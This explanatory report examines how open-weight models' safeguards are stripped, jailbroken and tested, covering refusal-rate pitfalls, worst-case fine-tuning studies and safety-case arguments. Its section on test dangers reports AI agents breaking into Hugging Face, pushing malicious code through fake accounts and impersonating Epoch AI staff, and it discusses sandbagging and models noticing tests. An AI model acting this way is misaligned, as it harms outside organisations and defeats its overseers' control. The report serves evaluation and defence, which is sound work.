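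Running a very large model is a more substantial obstacle than stripping it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast. At four bits per weight, the file takes up at least

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds about a fortieth of that, so a user would need more than 40 such cards just to load the weights. Some software can keep part of a model in slower memory, but the replies then come slowly. By the same arithmetic an eight-billion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

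Users don't have to own the hardware, though. Companies called inference providers run open-weight models in the cloud for their customers, as Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model both on its developer's service, with a filter active, and on another company's servers, where the official weights ran without a filter. An individual auditor could therefore use a 2.8-trillion-weight model without its developer's outer safeguards and without buying any hardware.

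Agarwal used unaltered weights, and a company willing to host those might refuse to host a stripped copy. If one agreed, the customer would only have to pay for an account instead of hardware. The other two obstacles would also shrink, because the customer would not need to know how to strip the model and the host would have a commercial reason to pick a copy that still works well.

Hosting restores some control, because a host can add safeguards outside the model and can withdraw the stripped model from all its customers at once. But the host decides whether to do either, and one that advertises an unrestricted model is unlikely to do much. Someone who rents bare machines and loads the model privately avoids even that supervision, but pays more and has to do more technical work.

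Hardware requirements therefore protect best against individuals with little money or skill, and only while no host offers them a copy with the safeguards removed. A developer's claim that a model's size is a safeguard depends on hosting companies the developer does not control, and the developer would need to check what those companies offer for as long as the claim is meant to hold.

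## Reading refusal rates in model cards

A model card is a developer's report on a model's properties and test results. Many cards include a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declined. The rate applies only to the unaltered model, and even for that model, the testers' choices can change it by tens of percentage points.

### How testers produce the figure

Testers send the model a set of harmful requests, grade each reply as a refusal or not, and divide the number of refusals by the number of replies.

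A refusal rate depends first on the requests in the test. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial offences. Experts wrote the harmful requests, and the set pairs them with harmless ones to detect models that refuse too much.

The simplest grader is a program that searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Scale AI, which runs the *FORTRESS* leaderboard, considers such keyword checks brittle. It instead uses a separate scoring guide for each request and a panel of AI models as judges. AI judges make mistakes too, as the overgenerous one in Jin and colleagues' study did. Scale AI reports one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests, and it keeps some requests private so that they don't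 end up in training data.

Testers also choose how often to send each request. Suppose they send each of N requests m times, and r_ij is 1 if the model refused request i on attempt j and 0 if it didn't. The usual refusal rate is the average over all replies:

refusal rate = (1 / Nm) · Σ_i Σ_j r_ij

A stricter measure counts a request only if the model refused it every time:

always-refused rate = (1 / N) · Σ_i Π_j r_ij

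In an invented example, a model receives 100 requests ten times each and gives 50 harmful answers in 1,000 replies, so its refusal rate is 95%. If all 50 answers came from the same five requests, the model always refused the other 95. If they came from 50 different requests, a persistent user could get harmful answers to half the set. Testing each request only once would give a refusal rate of about 95% in both cases, so the result would not distinguish them.

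Finally, testers have to decide what counts as a refusal. A model may give a warning and then answer anyway, or answer only part of the question. Counting requests that the provider's software drops can also inflate the refusal rate. Open-weight models can have a similar problem, because Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released separate filter models to run alongside theirs. If a developer measures refusals with the filter on, the result does not apply to someone who runs the model without it.

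### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

A July 2026 pilot test shows how much these choices matter. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports how 27 leading models responded to almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses. The organisation asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up.

The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. A grader that checked only the opening words would have counted both groups as refusals, giving a refusal rate of 72%.

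About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help that a web search wouldn't easily find. Full refusals presumably gave none, so roughly three quarters of the other responses gave that help.

Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers framed a request as research without changing its technical content. A developer could therefore report a much lower compliance rate by testing only requests that openly state a harmful purpose.

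Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms. At those rates, the same models would refuse about 75% of the questions in a test with nine about explosives for every one about buying firearms, and about 38% if the proportions were reversed.

Two of the 27 models were open models that others had already stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving these two out would raise the overall full-refusal rate from 57% to about 61%. Each model would also have only about 90 responses, so its refusal rate could be off by as much as ten points either way. A sample that size is large enough to tell a stripped model from an intact one, but too small to rank models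 with similar scores.

Tech Against Terrorism calls the pilot a deliberately conservative floor. That is reasonable insofar as the pilot asked only single questions, since a user who can follow up has more chances to get an answer. But the pilot covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and compliance with requests in the other 125 could be higher or lower.

The organisation ran a larger test in October, with more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed this time if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Refusing many milder requests therefore could not make up for giving a bomb recipe. Three in five models failed, but that share depends partly on how many stripped models were in the sample,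 because all of those failed.

On the same test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, and the edited version answered them in detail. The score of 97 was correct for the model Meta published, but it did not indicate how the edited version would behave.

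### Tampering tests in developers' reports

Few developers of open-weight models publish figures for altered copies. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards of 16 open models that were popular according to download figures from October 2025. Ten were language models, each the most downloaded 2025 release from a different organisation. The other six generate images or video, and earlier research had linked most of them to deepfakes.

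| Safety measure mentioned in the documents | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests under tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and their origins | 0 | 0 |

Of the ten language models, only OpenAI's gpt-oss had tampering tests, and OpenAI published a separate paper on its malicious fine-tuning. For the other nine, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, any published refusal rate applies only to the unaltered model.

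A developer may have run tampering tests without mentioning them, and the count doesn't measure quality, since a mention could be as short as one sentence. But Casper and colleagues warn that if nobody expects tampering tests, developers can do well with superficial safeguards, and everyone may miss how much harm an altered model could do.

Since then, outsiders have tested at least two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3, with their safety training removed. Outsiders can't always run such tests, because some major developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing.

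Developers have also begun to disclose other kinds of evidence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 with a launch post instead of a technical report (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But the post gave an unusually frank account of how Moonshot had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) before releasing the weights. Outside testers soon examined what the model was willing to do, which is separate from what it can do.

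### From 0.3% to 99.4%

In November 2026, FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro with harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple manipulation. Moonshot could truthfully have reported a 99.7% refusal rate for direct requests in a model card.

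An earlier FAR.AI test had a similar result. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but complied with 98% to 100% of them after manipulation. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not garbled by damage to the model.

Even without manipulation, a compliance rate of 0.3% offers limited protection against someone who keeps asking. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

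P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.3%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 231 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

A perfect refusal score only puts an upper limit on how often a model complies with harmful requests. A model that complies with 0.3% of them has about a 5% chance of refusing all of 1,000 independent requests, so testers who see no failures in 1,000 requests can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. With n requests and no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a perfect score on 100 requests still allows a rate of about 3%.

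The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose that a model always answers three particular requests out of 1,000 and never answers the rest. Its average compliance rate is 0.3%, but someone who wants one of the other 997 answers won't get it by repeating the question. More generally, if request i succeeds with probability p_i and the average of these probabilities is p̄, then

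1 − average of (1 − p_i)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

The right-hand side is the simple formula, so it tends to overstate how likely someone is to succeed by repeating one particular request. Repetition is useless if the model's settings make it always give the same reply to the same words.

The formula is wrong in the opposite direction when attackers learn from their failures. They can change the wording, and a method that works for one request may work for nearly all of them. One method Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a fixed text already published for the previous model, and it worked unchanged on every request they tried. An attacker with such a text doesn't need hundreds of attempts, because the first will probably succeed. At the 99.4% rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an attacker needs an average of 1/0.994 attempts, or just over one.

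A hosted model's provider may close a user's account long before the thousandth attempt to get past a refusal, but someone with a private copy can run a program that repeats the request all night.

### Questions and tasks

Most refusal rates measure how models respond to written questions, but people increasingly use models as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. A model may refuse to explain an attack but still help carry one out when it is given the work as a series of technical tasks.

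In July 2026, US and British government testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series. Their results, published by the US standards agency NIST, show that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits as an agent. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

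*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It could not have done so if it had refused the work. Yet in FAR.AI's test it almost always refused direct requests for help with cyberattacks. The two tests used different tasks, and a model might reasonably treat a simulated network as legitimate security work. Still, a developer who tests a model only with written questions has no basis for claiming that it refuses to hack.

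### What to print beside a refusal rate

A refusal rate is good evidence of a model's default behaviour, but not of a security boundary. It shows how often the unaltered model declines requests like those in the test, from people who ask plainly and don't persist. If the requests and the grader stay the same, comparing rates before and after an update can also show whether the model became more or less cautious.

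A low refusal rate is more conclusive than a high one. If a model answers a third of plainly harmful requests, its developer can't claim that it reliably refuses them. A high refusal rate doesn't show how the model would respond to a better attack.

Tech Against Terrorism puts it bluntly: "A refusal rate is not a safety rating." A developer who wants readers to draw conclusions about safety should print several other things beside it:

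- **The requests:** their subjects, languages and stated reasons, with a separate refusal rate for each subject and for agent tasks.
- **The grading:** what counted as a refusal, who or what graded the replies, and how often human experts agreed.
- **Repeated attempts:** how many times the testers sent each request, and the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.
- **The worst answer:** how much it would have helped an attacker, since an average can hide one severe failure.
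- **Harmless requests:** how often the model refused these.
- **Manipulation:** the compliance rate under the best attack the testers found, and what that attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives such costs for four leading models, and they differ more than a hundredfold.
- **Missing safeguards:** the results with outer filters off and, if outsiders can change the weights, after tampering, along with the testers' budget and how much ability the altered model kept.

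## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed its refusals and trained it further, it scored higher than human experts. Testing only the released version would not have shown what the model could do for someone willing to alter it.

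Both results come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who point out that refusal tests examine only the released model. Because attackers can change an open-weight model and its developer cannot recall it, a security claim about the model has to cover the most dangerous version an attacker could make. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on how dangerous that version is, so Tse and colleagues consider tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release.

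The same reasoning applies to a hosted model if the claim is meant to hold after the model is stolen. If the claim covers only customers who use the developer's servers, testers should leave the safeguards on, though a second test without them will show how much the claim depends on them.

### The steps of the test

Testers first choose which harms to test for. They should pick ones for which the model might be close to a capability threshold. OpenAI chose biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI that speeds up AI research, the third danger its policy tracks, because the model was far from that threshold and a little more training was unlikely to get it there. Testers also choose tasks that can stand in for each harm. They can't build a weapon to see whether the model's advice works, so most tasks are harmless exercises that need similar skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory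 procedure.

Next, the evaluators remove the refusals and check that the model now complies with nearly all harmful requests and has kept its other abilities. They need to count any remaining refusals separately, since these would otherwise look like wrong answers.

A model that no longer refuses may still lack training in the dangerous task, which a well-funded attacker could provide. Testers simulate this by fine-tuning the model on material from the relevant field. A company might also improve a model's knowledge of biology for good reasons and publish the model, which other people could then misuse.

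The model also needs the tools an attacker would give it, such as a web browser, a command line and a program that keeps track of its progress over a long task. These tools make it easier for the model to cheat on the test, so OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and searched the model's browsing records for signs that it had looked up answers.

A score means little without something to compare it with. Human experts' scores show whether the model has reached a professional level, and existing models' scores show whether it adds anything new. Ideally, testers strip the safeguards from the comparison models and train them in the same way, but this multiplies the cost of testing.

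Finally, testers should set a budget in advance that matches the attacker named in the claim. OpenAI assumed at least $1 million of computing, more than 800 times the price of stripping GLM-5.3. Testers can stop early if the model crosses the capability threshold, because the claim that it lacks the ability has failed. If it doesn't cross the threshold, they should report how its scores changed as they spent more. Scores that were still rising at the end suggest that a richer attacker would get further.

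Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker could steer it, delete some of its weights or merge it with another model. Casper and colleagues list which modifications to use in a worst-case test as an open research question.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a large computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, which few attackers could match.

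The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with minor adjustments to the settings, it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, they then trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning and to answer questions from public and private biology collections. In early experiments, it was furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

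The researchers compared the result with human experts, a version of o3 without refusals, and three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The expert baselines below come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
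| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple choice on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
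| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Above all three |

The model was therefore good at answering written questions and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more sets of questions with OpenAI. On average the trained model roughly equalled o3 and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by three to five points. According to OpenAI, SecureBio also did a wider assessment that included manual probing, and still found the trained model less reliable than o3 and its answers shallower.

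The team used extra computing power on each multiple-choice biology question by having the model answer it many times and taking the most common answer, but the scores didn't improve.

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted one as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The trained model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the released version was within the margin of error. It also attempted attacks on five simulated computer networks, but no model the team tested completed one without help.

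Training added so little partly because the released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. A browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that would hamper any long task, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Developers have since improved those skills, so the result is weak evidence about newer open models.

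Attackers can also keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the professional-level results:

P(solved within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the same as the one for repeated harmful requests. If α is below 1, each new attempt adds less, because the model tends to fail in the same way again. Reaching a 75% success rate would take an estimated 367 attempts per challenge. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off an alarm long before finishing.

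OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold in either field even after this training. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The study's main argument was that the trained gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. This comparison and the finding that the model would add little to what open models already offered contributed to the decision to publish it.

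The reasoning is sound, but any mistake in the assessment of o3 would carry over to the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they might have underestimated the model, because their training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

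### METR's review of the study

Before release, OpenAI had three outside parties check the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published an account of its part in October 2025.

OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version of a different model, o4-mini. It did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the work. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

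METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of the four biology tests then in use on which OpenAI's o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. A flaw in that test could therefore decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. METR's advice also led OpenAI to add the training set of procedures with deliberate mistakes, without which the study would have left the model untrained in the skill that mattered most to the result.

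According to METR, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High, including which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it judges the evidence as a whole and has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not what level of danger would have changed its conclusion.

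METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR counts eight in its own table.

METR points out that the study also leaves out the possibility that a biology company retrains the model on a larger scale than OpenAI assumed and publishes the new weights. Someone with few resources could then start from a more capable model than the study's imagined attacker had.

### The safety gap

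OpenAI spent heavily on one model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper measurement that other developers can repeat. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them. Ideally, testers would measure those capabilities by asking realistic dangerous questions and having experts check the answers. No such public test exists, and publishing one would itself be risky, so the toolkit multiplies two simpler measures:

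E = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = E(safeguards removed) − E(original)

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that the model answers correctly. The questions come from a test called WMDP. The toolkit counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, to keep refusals out of this figure. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing.

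The table shows the biology results after the team fine-tuned each model on 51 examples of compliance with harmful requests. E and the gaps are calculated from the team's published accuracy and compliance figures, with each gap calculated before rounding.

| Model | E, original | E, safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
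| Llama, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion (version 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap generally widens with model size, because larger models know more and removing the safeguards barely changes their accuracy. For the original Llama models, E is close to zero at most sizes, so someone who tested only those would see almost no difference between a model with one billion weights and one with 405 billion.

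A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. The two smallest Qwen models have small or negative gaps because they answered about three quarters of the dangerous questions from the start. The 70-billion-weight Llama breaks the upward trend because the original already answered 18% of them. E after removal is the useful figure for a safety claim about open weights. The gap shows how much a developer would mislead readers by reporting only the original model's E.

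E is a rough measure. A model that guessed at random among the four options and never refused would score 0.25. Multiplying the two averages also assumes that the model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and E will be too high if it is less accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, neither specially trained to resist tampering.

### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

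Governments also measure what models can do without safeguards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3 shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. For comparison, they ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off "to reduce refusals and enable measurement of maximal capabilities" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

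ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage towards a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

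The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models had done so in six or seven. For a security claim, the single success matters more than the average, since an attacker can often try again. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in.

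The comparison is a fair test of ability because the outer safeguards were off and Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards. It doesn't show how much each model would help an ordinary criminal, who would face the outer safeguards on the American services but could run Kimi K3 without any. The institutes don't mention training Kimi K3 for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so Kimi K3's scores are a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

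### How a test can miss a danger

Testers can miss an ability that a model has. In the safety gap study, the removal method made a large difference. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the eight-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with dangerous biology questions to 73%, while abliteration raised it to 98%. E was 0.53 after fine-tuning and 0.73 after abliteration. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to trivia questions by up to 23 percentage points, while abliteration hardly changed it. A developer who tried only fine-tuning would have tested a weaker model than an attacker could make.

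A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals would not necessarily stop this, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like a lack of ability. Training the model on the task should help, since it rewards correct answers. A large improvement after very little training would suggest that the model had been sandbagging. But this training works only where testers can recognise a correct answer.

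After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside targets during a British test in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better in the same situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. These findings concern the models' behaviour rather than their capabilities, but a model that can recognise a test meets one condition for sandbagging.

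Narrow tasks are another source of error. CAISI based its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wide. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model on three other sets of tasks. Kimi K3 did well on short technical exercises and was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the problems that required finding flaws in real targets. A developer could describe the same model as a strong hacker or an unsuccessful one by choosing among the three sets.

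Irregular's results also show that a reassuring score can quickly go out of date. At the end of 2025, every model with public results scored zero on the multi-stage scenarios. A model that is close to succeeding gets the same zero as one that is nowhere near, so testers need some tasks that the model can partly complete.

Too small a budget can make a test underestimate a model, just as weak methods can. AISI and CAISI limited each attack on the simulated network to 100 million tokens, and a model that ran out at step 17 might have gone further with more. Budgets also become outdated, because computing gets cheaper and attackers can use published weights for years. Even a million-dollar test therefore supports a claim only about attackers with that budget and the methods known at the time.

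### Dangers of the test itself

A capable model without safeguards is dangerous to the people testing it and to others. In 2026, several tests caused attacks on real organisations.

The most serious incident affected the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on a combination of models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models also reached other companies' customers, and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

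Anthropic found four incidents in tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, a practice Anthropic calls standard for such tests.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances...* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The developer the model targeted rejected its malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer control over network access, according to iTnews'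 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

This problem also occurs outside hacking tests. In October, agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, according to the group's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

Removing safeguards did not cause these incidents by itself, since the models also needed a route to the internet. Testers can close that route by default and check that it is closed, instead of relying on what they have told the model. OpenAI's alert changed nothing even though it came weeks before the breach, so testers also need someone watching each run with the authority to stop it.

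The altered model is also a danger after the test, because a model trained to be as harmful as possible is more useful to a thief than the original. OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss and described its methods only in outline. A smaller developer that runs the same kind of test needs to protect or delete the altered model, even if it plans to release the original openly.

### Worst cases and likely cases

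Critics can fairly object that such tests exaggerate the risk. Very few people have both a million dollars of computing and the skills of OpenAI's researchers, and those who do might make more progress by hiring biologists. If a developer withheld a useful model to prevent misuse by an expert who may not exist, many people would lose its benefits.

The objection is right that a worst-case test measures only what an attacker could get from the model, and that an estimate of expected harm also needs the number of people who would try. But a single expert can publish an altered model for everyone else to use. OpenAI's study also suggests that an attacker can add much of the danger cheaply, since most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Removing refusals costs little, and an ordinary programmer can connect a browser, although OpenAI also trained the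 model to use it, which was more expensive.

How much the objection matters depends on the result. If a model fails at the dangerous task even after $1 million of training, the generous budget makes the safety claim stronger. If it succeeds, the developer still has to find out how little money would have been enough, for example by repeating the test at $1,000 and $50,000. An ability that appears at $1,000 is a realistic danger by almost any standard, but if it takes $1 million, people can disagree about who would pay that much and how long the price will stay that high.

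## Claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer can claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model keeps failing at the task after testers have removed its refusals and trained it for the work. Stripping out the refusals does not weaken this claim, because someone who abliterates the model, switches off its filters or steals its weights ends up with roughly what the testers have already examined.

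### From the harm to the test

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument for cyberattacks. In outline it runs:

1. To cause the harm, an attacker would need the model's help with certain tasks.
2. A model that could give this help would also pass certain test tasks.
3. The model fails the test tasks, even without safeguards and with testers doing their best to make it succeed.
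4. It fails by a wide enough margin to cover anything the testers missed and any ability that people add later.
5. So the model cannot give an attacker the help that the harm requires.

In their example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Two sets of capture-the-flag exercises stand in for the attack, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To know which scores would be worrying, the developer needs to measure how non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search.

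Developers can't test every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest. They reason that if a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with anything harder. For each step of the argument, they list the assumption it needs and the ways that assumption could be false.

### Where the argument can fail

Developers can list and test familiar kinds of attack, but not kinds that nobody has seen yet. For unseen attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on watching how people use the model after release and taking it offline quickly if something goes wrong. That could work for a hosted model, although they note that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This approach fails for open weights, so a developer who publishes them has to foresee dangers that a hosting company could leave to monitoring.

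Starting with the easiest attacks is also risky, because tasks that are harder for people aren't necessarily harder for models. A model might fail a task that experts consider basic and still be useful for one they consider advanced.

The test tasks may not match the harm. A capture-the-flag exercise has a planted flaw and a definite end, while a real attacker doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer under pressure to release a model may choose tasks the model does badly on, and that testing skills separately can understate what a model achieves by combining them. Outside experts can check the choice of tasks, and experiments can show how people at each skill level perform. But the volunteers in those experiments don't have an attacker's motives or constraints, and a shortage of reliable human data makes the whole case less credible.

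A model may also fail a capability test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. When the expected attacker is sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no failures look accidental and further work brings little gain. Even then, a government might be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the developer could not match.

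Their remedy is a conservative threshold, which leaves room for a model to improve without becoming dangerous. Written as an inequality, the claim requires

s + e + g < t

The test directly measures only s, the model's score. The other terms are e, the ability that testers failed to bring out; g, what better tools and further training will add while the claim lasts; and t, the score at which the model becomes dangerous.

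The hidden part, e, can be large. In the safety gap study, the choice of removal method alone changed one Llama model's combined score by 0.2. For a developer who had used the weaker method, a margin of 0.1 would have been too small.

The size of g depends on how long the claim has to last. For a hosted model, g has to cover the time until the next test. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they decommission the system. Nobody can decommission published weights, so for an open model g has to cover whatever anyone adds for as long as people use the copies.

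Developers often don't publish t, as with OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss, so readers can't judge how wide the margin is.

Small doubts about individual steps also add up. The template treats each claim as true once the evidence supports it, but its creators suggest that attaching probabilities would be more accurate. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the first four steps, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that all four held.

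### What zero successes can show

Evidence for a missing capability often consists of a row of failures. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each of n independent trials, the probability that it fails all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

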